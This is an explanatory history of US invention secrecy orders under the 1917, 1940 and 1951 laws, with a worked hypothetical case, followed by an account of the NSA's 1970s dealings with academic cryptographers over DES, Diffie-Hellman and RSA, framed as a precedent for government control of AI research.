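# Patent secrecy orders and the 1970s dispute over cryptography research as a precedent for AI

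## Patents, classified information and private research, 1917–1951

A secrecy order from the US patent office forbids an inventor to disclose the invention in a patent application and holds back the patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 authorizes these orders, and officials can impose them on people who have never worked for the government or taken its money. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) used that law, along with export rules and research funding, to try to restrict academic work on cryptography, which is the study of how to design and break methods that keep messages secret or prove who sent them. The agency then withdrew the two best-known secrecy orders and settled for letting researchers choose whether to send it their papers before publication. In December 2026 the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause cryptography research, so the older dispute is now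 relevant to whether the government could make civilian AI research secret.

### The patent bargain and the limits of classification

To get a patent, an inventor publishes a description of the invention. In return, the government grants a temporary monopoly on it, which lasted seventeen years in the 1940s. The monopoly lets a firm earn back what it spent on research. Gross (2022) explains in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the published description helps other inventors build on the work and lets anyone make the product once the monopoly ends.

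A military user of an invention wants to avoid publication. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), retold an example that a navy patent lawyer had given Congress thirty years earlier. During the Second World War the navy had a copper-based hull paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of docking about every six. The lawyer said he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyze and make it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it "is a book which tells the complete story."

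The Patent Office kept all pending applications confidential, so withholding a patent was enough to keep the office from publishing the invention. A secrecy order also bars the inventor from disclosing it.

The government needs such a power because its ordinary classification system does not cover private work. Classified information is what the executive branch has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Officials may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government, according to the order's text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirmed in August 2026 that the order still sets the rules, in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification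 Decisions*.

Cryptology is on the order's list of subjects that officials may classify, so the NSA can classify a cipher that its own staff design. But if a professor works out the same cipher with her own money and without access to government secrets, the agency cannot simply classify it. President Carter's 1978 classification order explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of such non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Atomic energy is the main exception. A separate statute governs what it calls Restricted Data, which people describe as "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. The House Committee on Government Operations warned in 1980 that cryptographic information might acquire the same status, by regulation or by agreement, if Congress did not act.

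Officials have four ways around the limit on classifying private work. Patent law lets them put a secrecy order on a private invention. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in *Invention Secrecy* that these orders can cover even an invention that a person or company owns entirely and developed without government support. Export rules, chiefly the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), restrict sending weapons and related technical data abroad, and for a long time they covered encryption. An agency that funds research can attach conditions to the money. Officials can also ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily.

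President Truman established the NSA in 1952 by a memorandum that was still unpublished in 1980. The agency breaks foreign codes to gather intelligence and protects the US government's own communications. In 1980 it said it worried that open research in cryptography would show foreign governments that their ciphers were breakable, or encourage them to adopt better ones. It also worried that an outsider might publish principles similar to those in US government ciphers and so help a foreign power attack them.

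### Patent secrecy in two world wars

Congress first authorized patent secrecy on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The law applied only in wartime. If the Commissioner of Patents thought that publishing an invention might harm public safety or defense, assist the enemy or endanger the war effort, he could order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent until the war ended.

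On 1 July 1940, with Germany in control of France and the United States still neutral, Congress dropped the requirement that the country be at war before the commissioner of patents could withhold a patent. He could now do so for as long as he thought the national interest required. That August, the army and navy set up a joint Patent Advisory Board to advise him on which applications to withhold.

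A paper of February 1941 in the board's files pointed out that, under the new law, an inventor could still apply for a patent abroad, mail a description overseas or publish one at home before a secrecy order arrived. The paper proposed requiring a license for foreign applications, but not controlling material that was generally available to the public, because that looked like indirect control of the press. It conceded that complete control over the export of technical information "cannot be even approached except by complete censorship." Congress adopted the license requirement in August 1941. From then on, an inventor needed a foreign-filing license to seek a patent abroad on anything invented in the United States, and anyone who knowingly broke a secrecy order by disclosing the invention faced a $10,000 fine, two years in prison or both. The law still did not cover people who published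 without ever applying for a patent.

Gross reconstructed how the wartime office worked. An examiner who thought an application touched on national defense sent it to a special unit, later called the War Division, where technical staff from four agencies read it. One recommendation for secrecy was enough to trigger an order. Lifting an order required the other three agencies to agree, which could take two to six months, and the inventor could not appeal.

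Gross judges that the reviewers were generally careful, and agency records list roughly 19,000 applications that they examined without imposing secrecy orders. But the advisory board told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in June 1945 that its policy had been to impose an order whenever there was doubt. An assistant commissioner of patents had acknowledged in 1944 that many orders covered things unpatentable on their face.

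The House Committee on Government Operations gathered counts of the orders in force from Patent Office and military files:

| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| 15 December 1941 | 727 |
| 25 March 1944 | 7,397 |
| 31 December 1944 | 8,293 |
| June 1945 | 8,152 |
| 31 December 1945 | 799 |
| Late 1946 | 1,140 |
| 31 July 1951 | 3,435 |

The total number issued was higher, since reviewers lifted some orders along the way. According to Army records that Gross used, the total was 11,182 by mid-June 1945, or about one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war. The Secretary of Commerce spoke of more than 12,000. The share of applications sealed varied widely by field. In the broad category of computers and communications, which included radar, the office sealed between a quarter and a third of applications from 1942 to 1944. In the ten narrowest and worst-affected fields,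 among them cryptography, nuclear reactions and synthetic rubber, it sealed more than half at the height of the war.

### The order on Friedman's cipher machine

William Friedman, the army's leading cryptologist, and his assistant Frank Rowlett filed one of those cryptographic applications. It described the central idea of SIGABA. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015), an NSA history, calls SIGABA the most secure cipher machine of the Second World War. Such machines pass each letter through a row of wired wheels that swap it for another, and the wheels turn as the operator types so that the substitution keeps changing. The wheels in earlier machines turned in a regular pattern, which Friedman had exploited to break one of the machines. His first remedy was a punched paper tape that moved the wheels irregularly. Rowlett, who had the tedious job of making the tapes, realized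 that a second set of wheels could replace them. The two men applied for a patent on 23 March 1936, and a declassified list in the NSA's files identifies their application as the basic invention in SIGABA.

The US Patent Office's *Secrecy Order* on that application barred them from disclosing the invention "or any material information with respect thereto" to anyone who did not already know of it. If they had told someone before the order came, they had to warn that person about the order and the penalties. An attached permit let them discuss the invention with government officials directly concerned with the subject and with as few trusted co-workers as necessary. The order also stated that it did not indicate the invention's value, and suggested that they offer the invention to the government for its use.

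That advice suited a private inventor. Friedman and Rowlett were army employees, the government was already the assignee of their application, and the army was basing SIGABA, its most important cipher machine, on their invention. They still wrote to the Secretary of War to offer the invention to the government, in a letter now in the NSA's files. The case illustrates the order's terms, but it is a poor test of the power over private people because the government could have kept SIGABA secret without any patent law. In 1937 the army's Signal Corps had in fact decided that two other Friedman inventions were too important for anyone to file patent applications on them.

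The SIGABA order rests on the wartime law but may date from after the fighting ended. It cites an amendment of June 1942, and it uses the same forms as the US Patent Office's *Secrecy Order* (1947) on another Friedman application, which is stamped 16 May 1947. *Patents Respecting Inventions of William F. Friedman*, another list from the NSA's files, names seven of his applications as "Inventions in Secrecy." One of them, filed in October 1936, became a patent only in 2000.

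### What wartime secrecy achieved, and the release of 1945

The program appears to have kept inventions secret. Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945 and traced when other people began to use them. Words from secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. Secrecy orders were probably not the only reason, at least for radar. In July 1943 President Roosevelt approved a policy of suppressing all public information about radar, and the army asked war correspondents and contractors not to mention it.

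When secrecy orders sealed a large share of a firm's applications in a field, the firm was less likely to patent in that field afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. Patent counts cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying, though Gross thinks the pattern among small firms suggests they stopped inventing. He also searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont. Almost no chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy.

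Commercial loss was the main argument for ending the program quickly. The Secretary of Commerce wrote in September 1945 that most of the outstanding orders covered inventions with commercial as well as military uses. The commissioner and the defense agencies agreed to cancel all orders on 30 November, except those on applications that an agency specifically asked to keep. The War Production Board kept orders on only two subjects, a jet-type motor and a uranium power generator. The Signal Corps wanted to re-examine "secret signaling and cryptographic devices and systems." According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the release freed 6,575 applications and left 799 under orders at the end of the year. A handwritten Patent Office note lists 8,764 cancellations, but that count starts in July, so it presumably includes orders lifted before the general release.

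### From the wartime law to a permanent one

The 1940 law stayed in force because the war had not yet legally ended, and the number of orders began to climb again. Orders were still much easier to impose than to remove. *Replacement of the CCM* (1949), an army memorandum about possibly sharing SIGABA's principles with Britain, noted that releasing or even modifying an order required the unanimous consent of the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, as the wartime board was now called. In the case of an application by William Butement and two co-inventors, a corresponding foreign patent had already come out, and by May 1951 the board's members favored lifting the American order by eight to one. The Army Ordnance Department refused to agree, and the order lasted until 1959.

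Defense officials knew that such cases looked bad. They also feared losing the power to impose secrecy, since a formal peace with Germany and Japan would end the wartime authority and any secrecy still in force under it. In October 1949, three weeks after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the patent board reported that a peacetime secrecy law had "Urgent" priority in the Defense Department's legislative program. A House subcommittee heard a single witness on the proposal in May 1950, but no law resulted that year. The Korean War began in June, and Truman proclaimed a national emergency on 16 December 1950. After that, Congress was willing to give the department the peacetime law it had repeatedly requested.

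At a second hearing, in August 1951, a Defense Department patent adviser argued that the next war's weapons would come from inventions made in peacetime. Paul Rose, speaking for the American Patent Law Association, called the power to impose secrecy orders in peacetime "a drastic thing," but his association did not oppose the bill in principle and wanted a firm time limit. Representative Edwin Willis of Louisiana supported the bill but worried about its breadth. He said everyone had atomic weapons in mind, yet the law would also apply to things like the navy's paint and would let an official hold up a patent for a long time.

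The report on the 1951 bill justified peacetime secrecy by repeating the point that wartime inventions originate in peace, so the House committee was a little unfair when it complained in 1980 that Congress "never set down a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime." But nobody explained how to tell an invention like the bomb from one like the paint, and the bill left that judgment to the defense agencies. The House passed it in October without debate and the Senate without a recorded vote. Truman signed the Invention Secrecy Act on 1 February 1952, the same year he established the NSA.

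## How a secrecy order works under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

In July 1952, five months after Truman signed the Invention Secrecy Act, Congress moved it into the general patent statute as sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the US Code, where it remains with few changes. The central provision, section 181 (*Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*), has separate rules for inventions in which the government has a property interest and for those in which it has none.

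If the government has a property interest in an invention, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of the agency concerned thinks that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. For a private invention, which the government did not fund and has no property interest in, the commissioner must first think that publication might be detrimental and show the application to the defense agencies. One of those agencies must then conclude that publication "would be" detrimental.

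Congress left the boundary between the two groups unclear. At the 1951 hearings, the chief patent lawyer of the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the government had a "property interest" if a contract gave it only a nonexclusive right to use an invention. He was told that the committee's report would explain, but it did not, and the House Committee on Government Operations found the question still open in 1980. *DoD Patent Security Review Process* (2010), the directive that governs the Department of Defense's reviews, defines the interest as ownership of all or some of the rights, which seems to exclude a license. The question matters to university researchers because many work on federal grants. The House committee also complained in 1980 that the patent office was showing defense agencies applications in which only the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder of research, had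 an interest. By the committee's reading, only the foundation could have requested secrecy for those applications.

### From filing to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), formerly the Patent Office, screens every application when it arrives. This includes provisional applications, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of its manual for examiners. In 1980, examiners with security clearances sorted applications into chemical, electrical and mechanical inventions and compared them with lists of sensitive subjects. The office received 107,409 applications in fiscal year 1979, referred 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 were on applications that arrived with classification markings. The other 43 amounted to about one for every 2,500 applications filed.

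The main list of subjects is the Patent Security Category Review List, which names the technologies that parts of the Defense Department have asked to review. The list was confidential in 1991. The Federation of American Scientists' *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) reports that examiners were then still using the 24-page edition of January 1971, which had 21 groups of technology, with a few pages of revisions. They also had a secret list of militarily critical technologies, which was about 500 pages long.

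The researcher Michael Ravnitzky later obtained the 1971 edition. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010) reported that most of its entries were closely related to military uses, but some ranged more widely. Solar cells were subject to review if they were more than 20 percent efficient, as were energy conversion systems more than 70 to 80 percent efficient. The government refused a request for the list in use in 2010, and FAS now hosts a redacted edition from May 2009. An entry on the list leads only to a review, but inventors cannot fully check beforehand whether their subject is on it.

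Section 181 names two reviewers, the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role has passed to the Department of Energy. The president can designate other defense agencies. Presidents have added the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress added NASA. By 1980 the Justice Department had asked for only three secrecy orders, all on inventions from the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The NSA participates as part of the Defense Department. Defense officials testified in 1980 that the Central Intelligence Agency was not a "defense agency" under the Act, so it could request secrecy only for inventions in which it had an interest of its own.

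Anyone at an agency who reads a private application must sign and date an acknowledgment. Within the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) runs the review process. According to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*, its staff send each application electronically to the armed services and defense agencies, then return a collective recommendation to the patent office. The patent office does not refer inventions made outside the United States to agencies for review.

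When an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental, the commissioner "shall order that the invention be kept secret" and has no discretion to refuse. The House committee wrote that the patent office could do little more than try to dissuade the agency by arguing that the invention was already public. The Secretary of Defense usually did not form the opinion himself. The committee found that officials had delegated the authority far down the military and civilian ranks, and the 2010 directive formally gives it to the secretaries of the military departments and the director of DTSA.

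### The test of "detrimental to the national security"

The Act does not define "detrimental." President Carter's 1978 classification order set a higher standard, allowing officials to classify information only if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. The House committee considered the patent test "subjective and absolute" because no higher official reviewed the agency head's opinion and the patent office could not challenge it. The Federation of American Scientists also regards "detrimental" as a lower standard than "damage." On an ordinary reading, a disclosure could be unhelpful to the country's defense without causing any damage that an official could describe.

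Reviewers have partly closed this gap in practice. In 1991 a defense agency that received an application first had to decide whether its contents would qualify for classification under an existing security guideline. But reviewers could also recommend orders on unclassified information if the government controlled its export. The House committee looked for a rule requiring an application to meet the classification standard before an agency could keep it secret, but defense officials had not shown that one existed. Agencies applied the higher standard by custom, so a private inventor could not rely on it.

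### The three types of order

The patent office now issues three types of secrecy order. The Defense Department's guidelines for choosing among them date from November 1986, so the NSA did not have the same choice when it sought its cryptography orders in 1978.

A Type I order, the mildest kind, covers unclassified technical data that the owner cannot lawfully export without government approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), the owner may disclose the invention for "legitimate business purposes," including selling products in the United States, selling them abroad with any required export license, and professional scientific research. Everyone involved has to know about the order. In effect, the owner must obey export rules that already applied. The owner can also seek patents, through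 the agency that sponsored the order, in 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States. The European Patent Office has no such agreement, so the owner has to apply country by country.

The authority for using Type I orders on private inventions looks weak. It comes from a 1983 law that lets the Defense Department withhold technical data in its possession or under its control. *The Secrecy Order Program* acknowledges that the department also applied the procedures to applications outside its control. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act* justifies this with a generous reading of "control", under which patent applications qualify because the department has authority to review them.

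A Type II order applies when the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department, as most defense contractors do, and the application contains information that is classified or would qualify for classification. The owner handles the application like any other classified document and may discuss it with people who have the right clearance. In 1991 these orders gave a classification level but did not specify which passages were secret, so owners had to protect the entire application.

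The office uses a Type III order in all other cases. These include requests from agencies outside the Defense Department and inventions that would qualify for classification but belong to someone without a security agreement. The order forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, although the office often attaches a permit that relaxes the ban. A secrecy order on a private invention is known as a John Doe order, after the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's nickname for inventors outside the defense community. A private inventor under a Type III order may have to ask permission for each conversation about the invention, while a contractor with a similar invention can consult cleared colleagues at once. However, the private inventor doesn't have to follow the storage rules for classified documents.

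### What an order covers

An order applies to the invention itself in any form, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*. The owner may not publish a paper about the invention or explain it to a new employee unless the order or a permit allows it. The order also covers any other patent application that contains a significant part of the same material.

Friedman and Rowlett's order imposed a duty to warn people who already knew of the invention. An owner must now warn only those who are US citizens in the United States. An owner who has told a foreign national, or anyone in a foreign country, about the invention must not mention the order to that person and must report the disclosure to the patent office.

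In 1980 the patent office held that abandoning an application did not end a secrecy order, which remained in force until an agency lifted it or it lapsed. The House committee wrote that defense agencies "cannot have it both ways," because they argued the opposite when inventors asked for money. In those cases the agencies maintained that an invention had no recognizable value until the office had found it patentable.

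The patent office continues to examine the application while the order is in force. Under the USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings*, staff replace the electronic file with a paper one and pass it to a designated examiner. If the examiner finds the invention patentable, the office notifies the applicant and the agency and suspends the case until the order ends. Since late 2000, the office has published ordinary applications before granting any patent, but a secrecy order prevents this.

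The commissioner must also seal an application if the head of an agency makes a "proper showing" that even examining it might endanger the national interest. In 1980 the Defense Department had two sealed cases, which not even patent examiners with security clearances could see. The department's witnesses could not explain to the House committee what a proper showing was.

### One year, or twenty-seven

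An order lasts one year. The office renews it for another year each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. The 2010 directive therefore requires the Defense Department's components to re-evaluate their orders annually.

The Act suspends this yearly review during wars and national emergencies declared by the president. An order in effect during a war continues until one year after hostilities end, and an order in effect during a national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. When the Act became law, Truman's emergency of December 1950 was already in force, and no president ended it after the Korean War. The yearly limit therefore did not apply for the Act's first 27 years. The number of orders in force rose from its mid-1951 level to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between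 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended Truman's emergency on 14 September 1978. Agencies then had until 14 March 1979 to decide which secrecy orders to keep, and they renewed 3,300. Comparison with earlier totals suggests that they dropped several hundred when they had to review them, though some of those may have ended shortly before the review. The renewed orders included some from 1947, sponsored by the NSA, on one application filed in 1933 and two filed in 1936. The dates are consistent with Friedman's cipher machines.

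The emergency clause is still in the statute, but the USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025), a notice on the required paperwork, describes only the yearly renewals.

### Petitions and appeals

An inventor who wants an order lifted first petitions the commissioner. If the inventor argues that secrecy has become futile, the petition must set out the facts and should include copies of any earlier publications. The patent office forwards the petition to the defense agency that asked for the order, and that agency decides whether to grant it. The office expects about five of these petitions a year, and about twenty more from inventors who want a permit to tell someone about the invention or some other change to the order.

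The Act lets the owner appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office. Under the regulations, the owner must first petition the office, and has sixty days to appeal if the office denies the petition. The House committee noted that the 1951 bill had a similar requirement when it reached the House, but that legislators removed it. The office restored it by regulation, arguing that the people who knew most about a case should decide it first.

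Three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980. In each case the order ended before the secretary ruled, which gave the owners what they wanted but left no decision for later inventors to cite. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified or whether the Act was compatible with the First Amendment.

### Penalties and compensation

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison, the same maximum set in 1941. The commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned as of the date of the disclosure, and the owner then loses the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention.

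Owners who obey a secrecy order can claim compensation from the government. Under the wartime law, they first had to offer the invention to the government, as Friedman and Rowlett did, and could collect only if the government used it. The 1951 Act also covers damage caused by the order itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, the right to claim begins when the patent office notifies the owner that it would allow the patent but for the order, and ends six years after the patent issues. An inventor whose work is unpatentable therefore has no claim, even though the order was just as restrictive. People who made the invention while working full-time for the government cannot sue under this provision.

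The owner applies for compensation to the agency that requested secrecy. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just compensation, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who never applied to the agency can instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims after the patent issues.

The right to compensation had produced few settlements by 1980. Since 1945 inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand orders that its patent board had requested. The department had denied ten, settled three without litigation, and settled another five only after the inventors sued. Some payments were large. In 1961 International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus annual payments for a license. But army lawyers said that damages for secrecy were often a small part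 of such settlements, which mostly concerned patent infringement. Defense agencies also argued that an order did no harm if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy.

The case of David Pelton Moore shows how hard it can be to recover losses from a secrecy order. Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, applied in July 1955 for a patent on an explosive with a rubber binder. He was then negotiating with the United Mine Workers union to finance production. He received a secrecy order in March 1956, which lasted just over a year. Moore testified that it "totally ended" the union's interest, because he could no longer explain the invention to people who did not already know of it. He never learned which agency had asked for the order, since the patent office's forms did not name the agency until April 1980. He sued the government for using his invention without permission,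 but told the House committee that he was making no claim under the Invention Secrecy Act.

### Foreign-filing licenses

The Act keeps the requirement that inventors get a foreign-filing license to apply for a patent abroad within six months of applying in the United States. Under the process described in the USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses*, every US application counts as a request for a license, and the filing receipt normally shows whether the office has granted one. Inventors who want to file abroad first can petition separately, and the office generally answers within three business days if it sees no security concern. The license also lets inventors send abroad the technical data needed for the foreign application without a separate license under ITAR or other export rules, but it does not cover sending the same data for other purposes.

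After six months without a secrecy order, the inventor no longer needs a license to file abroad, which puts pressure on the reviewers to finish before then. In January 1980 the office had a backlog of about 27,000 applications waiting for security screening, or 64 working days, which left defense agencies less time for their own review. An agency can still obtain an order after six months, and the order stops further foreign applications, but the inventor may already have filed some.

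A person who applies for a patent abroad without a required license cannot get a valid US patent on the invention. Doing so willfully is a crime with the same maximum penalty as breaking a secrecy order. For honest mistakes, the patent office can grant a retroactive license unless section 181 covers the invention.

### An example from filing to rescission

Suppose Ruth Keller, an engineer with no government funding or contracts, invents a method of encryption. In April 2024 she describes it to a colleague in Ohio, a US citizen, and in May to a German engineer. The costs below use the USPTO's 2025 estimates of the time each petition takes and its figure of $447 an hour for a lawyer. They leave out the ordinary costs of getting a patent.

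| Date | Event | What Keller may say, and to whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Keller files a US application. | She may discuss or publish the method, subject to export rules. | None beyond ordinary patent costs |
| 25 March 2024 | Her filing receipt arrives without a foreign-filing license. The office refers her application to DTSA. | As before, but she may not apply for a patent abroad. | A separate license petition would cost $94 at the small-business rate, plus about $224 for a lawyer. |
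| 12 August 2024 | The NSA recommends secrecy and the office issues a Type III order without a permit. | She may discuss the method only with people who already knew of it. She warns her Ohio colleague about the order. She reports the German engineer to the office and may not tell him why. | She loses a licensing deal that she values at $200,000. |
| 4 September 2024 | Six months have passed since she filed. | The order still prevents her from applying abroad. | Possible loss of foreign patents |
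| 7 October 2024 | She asks for a permit to consult an engineer with a security clearance at a chip company. The NSA agrees in December. | She may now explain the method to that engineer for the purpose she gave. | $894 (two hours) |
| 3 February 2025 | The office notifies her that it would allow the patent if there were no order. | No change | She may now claim compensation. |
| 12 August 2025 | The office renews the order at the NSA's request. | No change | None |
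| 17 November 2025 | A Swiss researcher has published the same method. Keller petitions for rescission and encloses the paper. | No change, even though the method is public | $1,341 (three hours) |
| 15 January 2026 | The NSA refuses and the office denies the petition. She has until 16 March to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and does so. | No change | More of her lawyer's time |
| 1 June 2026 | The NSA gives way before the secretary rules, and the office rescinds the order. | She may publish again, subject to export rules. | None |
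| 15 September 2026 | The patent issues. | Anyone can read it. | She has until 15 September 2032 to claim compensation. |

Keller's two petitions have cost $2,235, and she has spent almost 22 months under the order. If she claims $200,000 for the lost deal and the government considers $80,000 fair, she can settle for $80,000. If she refuses, the agency may pay her at most $60,000, and she must sue for anything more. Posting the method online in September 2024 would have exposed her to prosecution and to the loss of both her patent and her claim for compensation. If she had published it in February 2024 and never applied for a patent, the patent office would have had no application to place under an order.

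## The NSA and the first academic cryptographers, 1975–1977

The academics who took up cryptography in the 1970s were used to publishing papers without asking the government, so secrecy orders were of little use against them. The first attempts to control their work therefore relied on research funding and export rules.

### Why governments had the subject to themselves

Governments have treated codebreaking as a state secret since the Renaissance, when they set up permanent offices to open and read letters. Kahn (1979) writes in *Cryptology Goes Public* that Venice allowed the death penalty for cryptologists who betrayed its secrets. American laws of 1933 and 1950 set fines and prison terms for revealing official cryptologic secrets. These laws protected the government's secrets and did not forbid private individuals from designing ciphers, but few had a reason to. Businesses sometimes encoded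 their messages and almost never tried to break a competitor's code.

In a 1981 internal history of communications security, the NSA described itself as having a "near-monopoly" on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. A few companies, mostly Swiss and other European firms, sold cipher machines, but many governments had begun to design their own. Little serious work on cryptography appeared in print. In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had published a paper that founded information theory. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1998), a classified NSA history that the agency partly released in 2007, dates academic cryptography from that paper but notes that the field did not yet have a market.

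Computers created a market for encryption. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect transactions at cash machines. The IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a cipher called Lucifer, but the company had found no use for it. Computer fraud was becoming more common, and a 1974 privacy law required federal agencies to protect their data on citizens. Telephone companies were also sending more long-distance calls by microwave radio. According to Kahn, an eavesdropper with about $60,000 of equipment could pick up the signal from five to ten miles away. The NSA knew by the early 1970s that the Soviet Union was intercepting American calls on a large scale, partly from its embassy in Washington.

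### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set computer standards for federal agencies, wanted a single encryption method for their unclassified data. It asked the NSA for help, and NSA officials disagreed about whether to give it. One side agreed with Frank Rowlett, the co-inventor of SIGABA, who had thought since the Second World War that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's.

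NBS invited proposals in May 1973 and again in August 1974, and chose an IBM proposal that built on Lucifer. The NSA gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the design. NBS published the result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in January 1977.

The sender and receiver of a DES message need the same secret key, a string of 56 bits (ones and zeros). There are about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and an attacker who has no better method can try them all. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's magazine, reports from declassified documents that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find than a 56-bit key.

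Martin Hellman, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie argued that even 56 bits were too few. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) gives the estimates from a workshop NBS held in August 1976. NBS officials said that trying every key would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought that special equipment costing $10 million to $12 million could finish the search in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that a $72 million machine could do it in a day by 1990.

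Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in the design that would let it read DES messages without searching for the key. The evidence for this is poor. In its secret 1981 history, the NSA stated that it knew of no attack except trying every key, and that its director had endorsed DES for some classified messages. But the writer added that he would not tell his readers if he knew the agency could break DES. The critics were right about the key, though, as the Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter one. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, still said in a 1979 speech that it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it.

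### Public-key cryptography

DES did not solve the problem of getting a secret key to both ends of a conversation. The NSA made keys and delivered them under guard, which is practical for an army but not for a public network. If 1,000 people each want to write privately to all the others, they need 499,500 different keys.

Diffie and Hellman found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. They worked with Ralph Merkle, who had studied the same problem at Berkeley before joining Hellman's group. The method uses remainders, as an example with small numbers shows. Anna and Ben openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. Anna secretly picks 3, raises 2 to the third power and sends Ben the result, 8. Ben secretly picks 4, raises 2 to the fourth power, divides by 11 and sends Anna the remainder, 5. Anna raises Ben's 5 to her secret power, which gives 125, and divides by 11, which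 leaves 4. Ben raises Anna's 8 to his secret power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 11 again leaves 4. They can use 4 as their key, although neither sent it. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5, and has to work out which powers Anna and Ben used. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knew a fast way to do it with very large ones.

Diffie and Hellman also described a more general system, in which each person has a public key for locking messages and a private key for unlocking them. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to build one, now known by their initials as RSA. Suppose Carol wants strangers to be able to write to her in secret:

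1. She picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. She publishes 55 together with a power, 3. These two numbers are her public key.
2. A stranger who wants to send her the number 4 raises it to the third power, which gives 64. He divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9.
3. Carol raises 9 to the seventh power, which gives 4,782,969, and divides by 55. The remainder is 4, the original message.

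The 7 is Carol's private key. To find it, she subtracts one from each prime, getting 4 and 10, and takes the smallest number that both divide evenly, 20. She then looks for a number that, multiplied by the public power, 3, gives one more than a multiple of 20. Seven works because 3 times 7 is 21. An eavesdropper could do the same only after discovering that 55 is 5 times 11. Rivest and his colleagues proposed primes of about 100 digits each. Multiplying two such primes is easy, but no one knew a practical way to recover them from the product.

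Carol can also use her keys in the opposite order to sign a message. To sign the message 4, she raises it to her private power of 7, divides by 55 and publishes the remainder, 49. Anyone can raise 49 to the third power and divide by 55, which leaves a remainder of 4. Only someone with the private key could have produced 49, so the message came from Carol.

### A secret that outsiders rediscovered

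James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had already developed the idea, which they called "non-secret encryption", by the early 1970s at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. They shared it with the NSA, but Britain did not acknowledge their work until 1997. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, traces the agencies' reaction to the Stanford work through their internal papers. Diffie and Hellman presented the general concept at a conference in June 1976 without a workable method. In July, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that they had little idea how to find one. Diffie and Hellman found one within about a month and published it that November in *New Directions in Cryptography*. An NSA official, Andrew Arenth, had already concluded in a memorandum for the record dated 15 October that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret.

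According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the NSA regarded the Stanford technique as classified but acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had developed it without access to classified material. The agency could not classify their papers, though it was still keeping its own papers on the subject secret in 1981.

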